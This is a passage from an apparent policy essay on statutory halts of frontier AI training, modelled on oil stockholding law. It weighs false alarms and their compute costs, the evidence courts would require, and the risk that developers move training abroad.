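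This example also weakens the objection, because it shows that governments pressure AI companies even without a halt law. A statute with written reasons, a quick court hearing and an expiry date would protect a company better than an unpublished framework does, but only if courts were willing to examine the evidence. In the Rosneft case, the German court accepted that even a low probability of harm was enough, and a similar test for AI would give a minister wide discretion.

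False alarms are likely, since officials would have to act on early and incomplete evidence. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence for the June directive, which stayed in force for 18 days. An unnecessary halt wastes computing time that nobody can recover, whereas an unnecessary oil release does little damage because the buyers pay for the oil and the state can buy more later.

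A short first order limits the money lost to false alarms. Stopping 100,000 H100s for two days costs about $14 million in rent. If only one alarm in ten is real, owners lose $142 million for each real danger stopped, or $457 million if the chips are B200s. Both figures are well below the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. The calculation leaves out product delays and assumes that the halt prevents the harm. Because a longer halt costs more, ministers should probably need stronger evidence for a 30-day halt than for a two-day one.

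The objection that AI developers would move abroad is harder to answer. Oil companies must hold stocks for the fuel they sell in a country, so they can't avoid the duty by moving their offices. But an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. It can send the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, about 12 terabytes, abroad in less than three hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

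Existing data centres can't move so easily, and the expected cost of a halt is probably too low to determine where companies build new ones. One 30-day halt every five years would take up 1.6% of a chip's time, and a levy could compensate the owner for most of the lost rent. Cheap electricity or a quick building permit could easily be worth more than avoiding the halt. A developer that fears losing a race may give the halt more weight, because falling behind would harm it more than losing the rent.

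A government could reduce the incentive to leave by applying the duty to every developer that sells models in its market, wherever it trains them, as Germany charges its oil levy on imported fuel. It could fine a developer that ignored a halt or ban the sale of its model. This would give a large market like the EU some influence over foreign developers, but none over those that sell nothing there, and it would not stop the training itself.
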